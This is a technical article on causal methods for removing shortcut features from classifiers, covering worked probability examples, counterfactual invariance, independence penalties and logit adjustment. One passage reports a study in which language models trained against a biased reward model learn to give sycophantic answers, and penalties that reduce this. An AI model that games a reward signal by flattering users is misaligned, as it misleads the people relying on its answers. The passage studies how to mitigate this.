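# Causal methods for removing shortcuts from classifiers, and the assumptions they need

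## What is shortcut learning, and what does a causal description add?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a classifier predicts a label from a feature that accompanies the label in the training data but may not accompany it in later use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that score well on the usual benchmarks but fail when conditions change. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists spurious correlation, dataset bias and simplicity bias as other names for much the same problem.

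The label is Y. The shortcut, S, is a feature that predicts Y in training but whose link to Y can change when the classifier is used. The content, C, is the part of the input that is relevant to Y and that S does not affect. In a photograph of a cow in a meadow, C is the shape of the cow and S is the grass. Causal methods start from an account of how S and Y came to be correlated and use it to determine how to obtain a predictor that does not use S.

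### Birds on the wrong background, X-rays from the wrong hospital

The standard image example is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the shortcut is the background, water or land. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background in the training set, while the test set splits each kind evenly between the two backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land.

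Those 56 images form a group, meaning the examples that share one label and one shortcut value. Waterbirds has four groups. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network in the ordinary way, it classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst. That second number is the worst-group accuracy. (It is a baseline from 2019. Methods designed for the problem now exceed 90%, as in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025).)

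In medical imaging, a shortcut arose in ordinary hospital data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with only 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking patients from these two systems by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana.

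Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, so the 0.815 is a rough figure. Zech and colleagues got stronger evidence from a follow-up experiment, in which they drew training sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall pneumonia rate, 5%, and varied only how unevenly the cases were split between the two hospital systems. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, which made the shortcut stronger, it scored 0.899 on the familiar hospitals but only 0.641 in Indiana. The COVID-19 detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* had the same problem, losing half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems.

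A second medical shortcut is the chest drain. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a tube, which is easier to spot on an X-ray than the collapse. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on data in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases showed a drain. Its AUC was 0.995 where drain and disease went together and 0.226 where they did not, which is far worse than guessing. The effect can be much smaller in data that nobody has deliberately skewed. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested a medical image model and found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They cite an earlier network that scored 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without. Their drain labels were not fully reliable, however, because a program had labelled the images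 without pneumothorax, and they found drains it had missed when they checked some of these images by eye.

### Why ordinary training keeps the shortcut

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, it looks for the classifier f with the smallest average loss,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. Nothing in this expression distinguishes C from S. Any feature that reduces uncertainty about Y reduces the loss, and a group counts in proportion to its size, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the Waterbirds objective.

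For example, let Y be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose C agrees with Y 75% of the time and S agrees with Y 90% of the time in training. If C and S are independent given Y, the odds for Y=1 are the product of a factor from C and a factor from S. The factor from C is 3 (0.75/0.25) when C=1 and 1/3 when C=0, and the factor from S is 9 when S=1 and 1/9 when S=0.

| C | S | Share of training data | Odds for Y=1 | Probability of Y=1 |
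|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 3 × 9 = 27 | 96.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 15% | 1/3 × 9 = 3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 15% | 3 × 1/9 = 1/3 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 35% | 1/3 × 1/9 = 1/27 | 3.6% |

In the two middle rows, where C and S disagree, Y is more likely to match S, so the optimal training predictor always follows S. C only changes how confident it is. This predictor is 90% accurate in training, but if the correlation reverses, so that S agrees with Y 10% of the time, its accuracy falls to 10%. A predictor that follows C is 75% accurate in both cases.

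ERM selects the first predictor, which uses both features, because its average training loss is 0.28 under the usual logarithmic loss, compared with 0.56 for the predictor that uses C alone. After the reversal, the first predictor's loss rises to 1.70, which is worse than the 0.69 from always answering "fifty-fifty", while the loss for C alone stays at 0.56. Even before the reversal, the first predictor fails on two groups, which its average accuracy doesn't reveal. These are the groups in which S disagrees with Y. Each makes up 5% of the training data, and the first predictor gets every example in them wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%, compared with 75% for C alone.

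Real networks roughly match the arithmetic. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) coloured handwritten digits so that, in training, the label matched the shape 75% of the time and the colour 80% or 90% of the time. In the test, the label matched the colour only 10% of the time. Their ERM network was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% accurate in the test. The same kind of network was 73.0% accurate in the test when given grey images.

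More data does not help here, since the table above already assumes unlimited data. Jones and Glocker (2025) state the general result in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. An idealised learner trained by ERM does not use an attribute exactly when, in the training distribution, the attribute's traces in the image add no information about the label beyond what the disease features provide. A better encoder does not help by itself either. Developers often freeze a large pretrained image model and train only a small classifier on its output. Kina and Petersen note that if a drain is detectable in that output and predicts the disease, nothing in its training prevents the small classifier from using it.

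Testing on held-out data from the same source will not expose a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left. The network learned to classify by location. It appeared to work perfectly on new pictures with the same arrangement, and its reliance on location showed only when the shapes were moved.

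(Waterbirds differs from the small example in one respect. A bird's shape is in principle enough to name it, so a network could do well without the background and still fail to learn that rule. Why that happens is a question about how networks train, and no change to the table would answer it.)

### Arrows, common causes and selection

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from A to B when A directly influences B. The arrows describe the effects of interventions, which set a variable from outside and override whatever normally determines it. If A → B, then setting A changes B, but setting B does not change A. The graph represents a list of assignments, one per variable, each computing the variable from its direct causes and independent noise. An intervention replaces one assignment and leaves the others unchanged.

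S and Y can be correlated without either influencing the other, through confounding or selection. In confounding, a common cause affects both. In the pneumonia data, the common cause is the hospital system. It determines which patients arrive, and so how common pneumonia is, and it also leaves marks on the image, such as the metal token that technicians place in the corner. In selection, the label and the shortcut both affect which examples enter the dataset. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film-review dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the rating in the dataset even if the two are unrelated among films in general.

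The graph also shows whether a prediction task is causal, meaning the input causes the label, or anti-causal, meaning the label causes the input. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) introduced this distinction. It uses handwritten digits as an example of an anti-causal task, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The direction matters because a mechanism tends to stay the same when its inputs change. In an anti-causal task, P(X | Y), which describes how labels produce images, can stay the same when the label frequencies change, but P(Y | X), which a classifier estimates, generally does not.

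In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) suggest telling causal tasks from anti-causal ones by asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. If a skin lesion is labelled by biopsy, the edit would not have changed the label, so the task is anti-causal. If a dermatologist labels the same lesion by looking at the image, the edit would have changed the label, so the task is causal. The biopsy dataset also has a selection problem, because doctors only send suspicious lesions for biopsy.

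The test does not settle every case. A label extracted from a radiology report may reflect the image, or a blood test the radiologist had also seen. People also disagree about ordinary photographs. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which one character argues, against Schölkopf, that most image classification is causal because human annotators produce the labels by looking at the pixels.

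### Four worlds, one table

Observational data alone generally do not determine the causal graph. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) illustrates this with the reported correlation between storks and human births. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. Distinguishing these cases using only the two numbers requires further assumptions.

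The small example has the same ambiguity. In its training data, S and Y agree 90% of the time, and each value is equally common. Here are four worlds that produce exactly that pattern.

- Y causes S. Doctors insert a drain in 90% of patients with the disease, and 10% of the others have one for some different reason.
- S causes Y. The feature is a real cause of the label, which follows it nine times in ten.
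- A common cause drives both. There are two equally large hospitals, each with its own typical label and typical S, and every patient matches each of these, independently, about 94.7% of the time.
- Selection. S and Y are unrelated in the population, but the dataset takes in every case where they agree and only one in nine where they disagree.

If C depends only on Y, the joint distribution of C, S and Y is identical in all four worlds, so ERM returns the same predictor in each. The worlds differ in how useful S is after training. In the selection world, S is right only half the time in the whole population. In the two-hospital world, S is worthless within either hospital. In the drain world, S stays 90% accurate as long as doctors keep their habits, but it is of little use in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis have no drain yet. In the world where S causes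 Y, S is not a shortcut, and discarding it would be a mistake.

With more than two variables, patterns of independence rule out some graphs, though Schölkopf and colleagues say several typically remain. Jones and Glocker conclude that every method for removing bias, and every metric for measuring it, assumes some causal structure. That assumption includes a judgement about purpose. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) describes medical datasets in which disease differs between patient groups for biological reasons, and ERM is the appropriate method for these datasets.

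### What the analyst has to supply

An identifying assumption is a condition under which the training data determine the shortcut-free predictor. The small example shows why one is necessary. Without names, its features are just one that is right 75% of the time and another that is right 90% of the time. No statistic computed from the table identifies the second as the unreliable one, so that information has to come from someone who knows that the feature is a background or a hospital token.

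Even then, the training data may not vary enough to remove the shortcut. The method in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) uses a recorded value of the shortcut for each training example. It also requires overlap, which means that every combination of label and shortcut value has positive probability in training. Real inputs do not give C and S as separate variables. If every waterbird in the training set were on water, "waterbird" and "water" would describe the same pictures, and knowing that the background is the shortcut would not show what a waterbird looks like away from water.

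The way the data were collected can help identify the shortcut. An environment is a part of the training data collected under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital. If S agreed with Y 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, while C agreed with Y 75% of the time in both, the analyst could identify S as the likely shortcut without anyone having labelled it. The analyst still has to assume that a relationship that is stable across these environments will also be stable in the next one.

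Finally there is the question of which changes the classifier should survive. The shift family is the set of distributions over which a method promises good performance. Makar and colleagues let the link between shortcut and label vary freely and hold everything else fixed. For the small example their family is

P′(Y, C, S) = P(Y) · P(C | Y) · P′(S | Y),

where only the last factor may differ from training. Veitch and colleagues use a similar family, in which the causal mechanisms and the frequency of each label stay the same and only the confounder or the selection rule changes. They fix the label frequencies because a change in those alters a classifier's error even with no shortcut around.

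Let q be the rate at which S agrees with Y in use. A classifier that follows S has accuracy q, and one that follows C has accuracy 75% whatever q is. The ERM predictor is therefore more accurate as long as q stays above 75%, and a hospital that could be sure q would be 85% would lose ten percentage points of accuracy by giving up the shortcut. Dropping S makes sense when q might fall below 75%, or when accuracy in the minority groups deserves more weight than their size gives it. The 75% figure assumes that P(C | Y) does not change. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine and then used with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners. A change like that can degrade the content itself, and it lies outside both families.

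## What must be true of a classifier that ignores a shortcut?

A classifier ignores a shortcut if changing the shortcut, and nothing else, would leave its predictions as they were. Veitch and colleagues call this property counterfactual invariance. Write X(s) for the input as it would have been had S taken the value s. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to S if

f(X(s)) = f(X(s′))

for all values s and s′, except perhaps on inputs of total probability zero.

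The definition formalises a common stress test, in which someone edits "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and checks whether the predicted sentiment changes. It compares each input with an altered copy, which is different from testing whether S predicts Y. In an example from *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), reviews that mention pizza tend to be positive and reviews that mention sushi tend to be negative. These words predict what the reviewer thought of the meal, but swapping them would not change it.

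Ordinary data never contain both X(s) and X(s′) for the same case. A patient either had a chest drain when the X-ray was taken or did not. Veitch and colleagues therefore used causal graphs to work out what an invariant classifier's predictions must look like in observed data.

### Which parts of the input the shortcut affects

They divide the input into three parts by cause and effect. S does not affect the content, C. It does affect the trace, T, which has no causal connection to Y, and the mixed part, M, which is a cause or an effect of Y. The analyst does not have to say which words or pixels belong to which part.

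Their example of the causal direction is predicting from the text of a product review whether shoppers will vote it helpful. Y is the vote and S is the review's sentiment. Arrows run from S to T and M. Arrows also run from C and M to Y, because shoppers read the text before they vote. If enthusiastic reviewers write longer reviews, and the added length helps readers, then length belongs to M. S and Y can also be linked outside the text. For example, if books attract happier reviewers and more generous voters, product type is a common cause of sentiment and votes.

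In the anti-causal example, the classifier predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and S is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so arrows run from Y to C and M, and from S to M and T. An actor's name can belong to M. If Adam Sandler appears in good comedies but in bad films of other genres, his name predicts a high rating in reviews of comedies and a low rating in reviews of other films.

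The link between S and Y is purely spurious if Y is independent of X given C and S, meaning that once C and S are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. The small example meets this condition because C and S are its whole input. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) gives a medical example that does not meet it, in which heart conditions look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults.

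### What invariance implies for ordinary data

An invariant predictor can only use C, so if the graph makes C independent of S, the predictions must be independent of S too. Two rules are enough to find these independences. A path through a common cause or a chain of arrows carries dependence unless we hold the middle variable fixed. A path where two arrows meet at the same variable carries dependence only if we hold that variable, or an effect of it, fixed.

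In anti-causal data, every open path from C to S runs through Y. Conditioning on Y blocks these paths, so if a classifier ignores S, its output f(X) is independent of S given Y, whether confounding or selection produced the link between Y and S. In the small example, which is anti-causal, C equals 1 in 75% of cases with Y=1 whether S is 1 or 0, so a classifier that follows C satisfies the condition. The ERM predictor violates it as badly as possible, because among these cases it predicts 1 whenever S=1 and never when S=0.

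The classifier that follows C does not satisfy the simpler condition that f(X) is independent of S. It predicts 1 for 70% of cases with S=1 and 30% of cases with S=0. These rates should differ, because Y=1 is more common among cases with S=1.

In the causal direction with confounding, the result is reversed. The path from C to S is C → Y ← U → S, where U is the common cause. Two arrows meet at Y, so C and S are independent unless we condition on Y. Suppose half of all reviews are positive reviews of books and the other half are negative reviews of clothes, so the product type is U and the sentiment is S. Half of each kind mention a rival product, which is the content C. A review has a 10% chance of a helpful vote (Y), plus 40 percentage points if it mentions a rival and another 40 if it is about a book. Mentions of rivals are equally common in positive and negative reviews overall. Among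 the helpful reviews, however, 64% of the positive ones mention a rival, compared with 83% of the negative ones, because a clothing review that doesn't mention a rival has only a 10% chance of a helpful vote, while a book review that doesn't has a 50% chance. A predictor that uses only C therefore satisfies the unconditional version and fails the conditional one.

With selection instead of confounding, the path is C → Y → selection ← S. This path is open because the dataset contains only selected examples, and fixing Y closes it. But if M affects Y, fixing Y also opens a path through M. The conditional version is therefore guaranteed only when the link is purely spurious.

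| How the data arose | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal | f(X) independent of S given Y |
| Causal direction, confounding but no selection | f(X) independent of S |
| Causal direction, selection but no confounding, purely spurious link | f(X) independent of S given Y |

If causal-direction data have both confounding and selection, neither condition follows. The graphs also leave out any common cause of C and S, such as a hospital that treats sicker patients and uses a different scanner. Veitch and colleagues note that if such a cause exists, their method would discard more information than it needs to.

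These conditions have names in algorithmic fairness, where S is a protected attribute such as sex or race. Independence of S is called demographic parity, and it means that each group receives positive predictions at the same rate. Independence of S given Y is called equalised odds, and it means that error rates are the same in each group. The two usually conflict, and the causal graph gives a reason to prefer one. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) adds a third criterion, calibration, under which people who receive the same prediction are equally likely to have a positive label, whatever their group. Calibration corresponds to selection that depends on the protected attribute and the other inputs, for example when a bank has repayment records only for people who became its customers.

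### From conditions to penalties

To train for these conditions, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions:

MMD(P, Q) = sup_ω ( E_P[ω] − E_Q[ω] ).

Here ω ranges over a class of smooth functions of limited size, and the MMD is the largest difference in average value that any of them shows between P and Q. With a suitable class it is zero only when P and Q are identical. For a binary label and shortcut, the penalties are

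marginal: MMD( P(f(X) | S=0), P(f(X) | S=1) )

conditional: Σ_y MMD( P(f(X) | S=0, Y=y), P(f(X) | S=1, Y=y) ).

Training then minimises the average loss plus λ times one of these penalties, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Every training example needs a recorded value of S or a stand-in for it. The conditional penalty compares examples separately within each label, so each comparison uses fewer examples and the estimate is noisier. Makar and D'Amour compare it with a penalty combined with reweighting, which does not split the examples by label. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) develops a conditional penalty that does not require a categorical label.

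The wrong penalty can make a classifier less accurate and cause it to use the shortcut. In the small example, the most accurate predictor that satisfies the marginal condition is right only 56.4% of the time in training, compared with 75% for C alone. One predictor with 56.4% accuracy follows C when S=0, but when S=1 it predicts 1 in only three-sevenths of the cases where C=1. It uses S to cancel the difference in how often C=1 occurs between S=0 and S=1, so the penalty has created the dependence it was supposed to remove. Makar and D'Amour prove more generally that, for anti-causal data with a purely spurious link, the best predictor whose risk does not change with the correlation between S and Y violates the marginal condition whenever S and Y are correlated.

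### Why satisfying the condition is not enough

Satisfying the condition for its graph is necessary but not sufficient for a predictor to be invariant. Suppose the small example had a second content feature, D, that also agrees with Y 75% of the time and is independent of C and S given Y. A classifier that follows C when S=0 and D when S=1 is right 75% of the time in all four groups, so its predictions are independent of S given Y. But it is not invariant, because changing S flips its prediction whenever C and D disagree, which happens in 37.5% of cases.

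This is because the condition concerns distributions, while counterfactual invariance concerns individual cases. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that if a binary prediction is positive half the time for each value of S, the share of individuals whose prediction would stay the same if S changed could be anything from 0% to 100%. They also show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is counterfactually invariant only if S affects none of its inputs. If S affects every input variable, then generally only constant predictions are invariant. The exceptions form a set of models with measure zero, but the model for a dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds could well be one of them.

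Anthis and Veitch nevertheless prove that the fairness criteria are equivalent to counterfactual invariance in their graphs. Their proof assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data follows from the graph and none results from effects that happen to cancel. The classifier that switches between C and D relies on such a cancellation. Faithfulness is a common assumption about natural processes, but it seems harder to defend for a predictor optimised to remove a dependence.

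In *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) give an independence condition that does guarantee invariance, though in a weaker sense that compares distributions of outcomes. The guarantee requires that the causal graph is known, that the confounding variables are measured, and that the unobserved influences on the input can be recovered exactly from what was observed. The last requirement can't be tested, and they argue that any method with such a guarantee needs a comparably strong assumption. In simulations that violated their assumptions, their penalty did about as well as the one from Veitch and colleagues.

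When people can write the altered inputs themselves, they can train a model directly on how its answers to the original and altered inputs compare. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. They asked for answers of equal quality, not identical wording, and only for pairs where the difference should not matter to the answer, since some medical questions have different right answers for men and women. Producing the X-ray a patient would have had without a drain is much harder than editing a prompt, so the independence conditions remain useful despite the gap.

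How much the gap matters depends on the goal. Risk invariance, which requires only that the expected loss be the same for every distribution in the shift family, is weaker than counterfactual invariance. Makar and D'Amour show that in their anti-causal setting the conditional version is enough for it. Let R(s, y) be the average loss in the group with shortcut s and label y. The loss in use is then

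Σ_y P(y) Σ_s P′(s | y) R(s, y),

where P′(s | y) is the only factor that changes. If predictions are independent of S given Y, then R(0, y) = R(1, y), and the changing weights make no difference. The classifier that switches between C and D is therefore 75% accurate at any strength of the shortcut. That may satisfy a hospital that cares about its overall error rate, but not a patient whose diagnosis depends on a hospital token.

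### When the invariant predictor is also the best one

A constant predictor is invariant, so invariance alone does not make a predictor good. The natural choice is the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss. Veitch and colleagues ask when this predictor also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor in a target domain with the same causal mechanisms and label frequencies as the training data.

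For anti-causal data, the best prediction from C never changes. That prediction is P(Y | C), which by Bayes' rule depends only on P(C | Y) and P(Y), and both stay the same. The result also holds in the causal direction when there is selection, no confounding and a purely spurious link.

Confounding in the causal direction requires one more assumption. The link must be purely spurious, and the content and the confounder must contribute to the label separately:

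Y = g(C) + h(U) + noise,

where the noise averages zero whatever C is. The review example above has this form, because a mention of a rival adds 40 points for books and clothes alike. Now suppose instead that mentioning a rival always makes a clothing review helpful and always makes a book review unhelpful. If 90% of the training reviews are about clothes, the best invariant predictor treats a mention as a sign of helpfulness and is 90% accurate. On a site where 90% of reviews are about books it is 10% accurate, even though half of all reviews are helpful in both places. It never used sentiment, and it failed because the meaning of the content changed.

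Veitch and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, the best invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case loss of any predictor, including those that use S, if the link is purely spurious and the training data have overlap. Roughly, any advantage a predictor gains from S under one correlation becomes a disadvantage when the correlation reverses, as it did for the ERM predictor in the small example. Overlap ensures that the reversed distribution is among the possible targets. An analyst who knows the correlation in the target can do better by using S, as some test-time correction methods do.

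If the link is not purely spurious, invariance can force a classifier to ignore useful evidence. Suppose the whole input is a single sign that appears exactly when Y=1 and S=1. An invariant classifier has to ignore the sign because it disappears when S changes. But in every possible target, Y=1 whenever the sign appears, so a classifier that uses it is always better.

Anthis and Veitch ran a small test of income prediction on census data with an artificial protected attribute. When they made the attribute predictive through selection on the label, the ordinary predictor was 87.7% accurate on the biased data and the counterfactually fair predictor was 86.1% accurate. On unbiased data, the fair predictor did better, with 86.6% accuracy against 85.7%, and about matched a predictor trained on unbiased data. The differences are small but in the direction the theory predicts.

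### Experiments on text

Veitch and colleagues tested their penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model, on three kinds of data. The first had an artificial shortcut, so they could produce exact counterfactuals. They labeled Amazon clothing reviews as positive or negative by star rating and attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the". They selected examples so that suffix and rating matched only 30% of the time, which left 13,315 for training. The text expresses the rating, so the data are anti-causal and the conditional penalty is the right one. Swapping the suffixes flipped as few as 1.4% of predicted labels with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% for the best model with the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

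The second experiment used the sentiment of real reviews as the shortcut. In the anti-causal task, the model predicted whether a product had the tag "Clothing". In the causal task, it predicted whether a review had many helpful votes. The experimenters correlated sentiment with the helpful-votes label by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews. Strictly, this makes sentiment a direct influence on the label, although C is still independent of S. The experimenters then swapped positive and negative adjectives and measured how far the predictions moved. In each task, the matching penalty made predictions more stable. In the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made them less stable, as the arithmetic above suggests it can.

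They also varied the correlation in the test data. Sentiment and label matched 30% of the time in training, and when they matched 80% of the time in the test data for the causal task, the unpenalised model did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy as the correlation changed, but were somewhat less accurate under the training conditions.

The third dataset was MNLI, in which a model decides whether a second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "not" in the second sentence are a shortcut for contradiction. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit an assigned label, so the task is anti-causal. The conditional penalty substantially raised worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every example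 the same label and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

Later work applied the penalties to reward models, which score a language model's answers and learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put the phrase "Yes, you are right." in front of the better answer 80% of the time and the worse answer otherwise. They trained language models against the resulting reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 were sycophantic for 92.7% of prompts with no penalty, 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. Their causal graph implies the marginal condition, but in this dataset the label determined where the phrase went, which favours the conditional one.

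Their other results are less clear-cut. On film reviews where mentions of acting were the shortcut, the conditional penalty reduced the measured bias most but lowered accuracy from over 70% to between 55% and 61%. The marginal penalty raised accuracy to between 86% and 90%. But this is a poor test of the theory because they had filtered the data so that every positive review mentioned acting, which removes overlap.

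Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence condition is right for every kind of link between a shortcut and the label. On coloured digits, their method of choosing the condition from the causal graph reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 30.9% for ERM and under 30% for standard marginal and conditional penalties. Those penalties compared environments instead of colours, so the difference reflects the choice of variable as well as condition. Kaur and colleagues can sometimes infer the kind of link from data collected in several environments. If the environment is also correlated with the content, they can no longer use the data to tell a shortcut caused by the label from one linked to it by confounding or selection. Someone who knows how the data were collected then has to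 specify the kind of link.

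## How does logit adjustment remove a labelled shortcut?

Logit adjustment corrects a classifier's scores for how often each label and shortcut value occurred together in training. These scores, called logits, are unnormalised numbers, one per class. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the class probabilities, so with two classes the difference between the logits is the log-odds. The method requires a recorded value of the shortcut S for every training example. It gives an explicit formula for one predictor, whereas the independence conditions above only narrow down the possible predictors.

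### From rare classes to rare groups

Researchers first used logit adjustment to correct for class imbalance, where some labels are much rarer than others. If 1% of images show a lynx and 99% show a cat, a classifier that always answers "cat" is 99% accurate. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) therefore aims to minimise the balanced error, the average of the error rates in each class. The classifier that always answers "cat" has a balanced error of 50%.

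The classifier with the lowest balanced error picks the label y that makes the input x most probable, which is the label with the largest P(x | y). Ordinary training estimates P(y | x) instead, but Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(x | y) ∝ P(y | x) / P(y),

where the omitted factor is the same for every label. It is therefore enough to subtract ln P(y) from each logit of an ordinary network. If the network gives an image odds of 1 to 9 for lynx, the corrected odds are 11 to 1, because cats were 99 times as common in training.

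Menon and colleagues cite uses of logit adjustment in two-class problems from the 1990s. They tested it on neural networks, including on a version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Subtracting the logarithms reduced the balanced error from 27.2% to 22.6% on this dataset, and from 38.7% to 34.0% on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

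With a shortcut, some groups are rare even if no class is rare. In the small example, both labels are equally common, so subtracting ln P(y) has no effect. But the four groups make up 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the training data. *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning* (Hong and Yang, 2021) and *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the correction from class frequencies to the joint frequencies of label and shortcut.

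### Subtracting the shortcut's contribution

Suppose S is readable, meaning that the input x reveals its shortcut value s, as a photograph shows whether the background is water or land. Then Bayes' rule gives

P_train(y | x) = P(x | y, s) · P_train(y, s) / P_train(x).

The factor P(x | y, s) describes which inputs a label and a shortcut value produce together. It has no subscript because the method assumes that it is the same in training and in use. P_train(y, s) is the group's share of the training data. In logarithms,

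ln P_train(y | x) = ln P(x | y, s) + ln P_train(y, s) − ln P_train(x).

The last term is the same for every label, so it does not affect the comparison between labels. Subtracting ln P_train(y, s) from the logits therefore leaves ln P(x | y, s), up to a constant, which gives the best predictor for a population in which all groups are equally common.

In the small example, 45% of the training data have S=1 and Y=1, and 5% have S=1 and Y=0, so the shortcut contributes ln(45/5) = ln 9 to the log-odds of Y=1 when S=1. If C=0 and S=1, the training odds of Y=1 are 3. Subtracting the shortcut's contribution gives ln 3 − ln 9 = ln(1/3), which changes the prediction from 1 to 0, in agreement with C. When S=0, the shortcut contributes −ln 9, so subtracting it raises the odds of Y=1.

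| C | S | Training odds for Y=1 | Shortcut's factor | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27 | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 3 | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 1/27 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 25% |

The corrected probability depends only on C, so the correction recovers the predictor that uses C alone, even though training did not specify which part of the input was C. This predictor is 75% accurate however often S agrees with Y.

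### Which label frequencies to keep

Subtracting ln P(y, s) from the logits makes all groups count equally, which also makes the labels count equally. Subtracting ln P(s | y) instead removes only the link between label and shortcut, because P(y, s) = P(y) · P(s | y) and ln P(y) therefore stays in the logits. The result is the predictor for the balanced distribution, in which S is independent of Y and each label is as common as in training.

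The two versions agree when the labels are equally common. Suppose instead that only 10% of patients have the disease (Y=1), while C and S are as reliable as before. A patient with C=1 and S=1 then has training odds of 1/9 × 3 × 9 = 3, or a 75% chance of disease. Subtracting ln P(s | y) removes the factor of 9 and leaves odds of 1/3, or a 25% chance, which is the correct probability for a patient with C=1 in this population. Subtracting ln P(y, s) leaves the prediction at 75%, because sick and healthy patients with S=1 are equally numerous in training.

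A doctor who wants to know this patient's risk needs the 25% estimate. But the version that produces it is useless as a yes-or-no classifier. It never estimates anyone's chance of disease at more than 25%, so it misses every sick patient, even though it is 90% accurate. The version that equalises the labels is 75% accurate in every group.

These corrections take several forms in published methods. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, use ln P(y | s), as do Hong and Yang. This differs from ln P(y, s) only by ln P(s), which is the same for every label and so cancels. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, give a version for unequal label frequencies that is equivalent to subtracting ln P(s | y). The same term appears in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*,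 where Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) calculate how far a shortcut shifts a language model's log-odds.

| Term | Label frequencies after subtracting it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| ln P(y, s) | Equal | Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues |
| ln P(y \| s) | Equal | Hong and Yang, Tsirigotis and colleagues |
| ln P(s \| y) | As in training | Matton and colleagues |
| ln [P(y, s) / (P(y) P(s))] | As in training | Sun and colleagues |

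### Correcting after training or inside the loss

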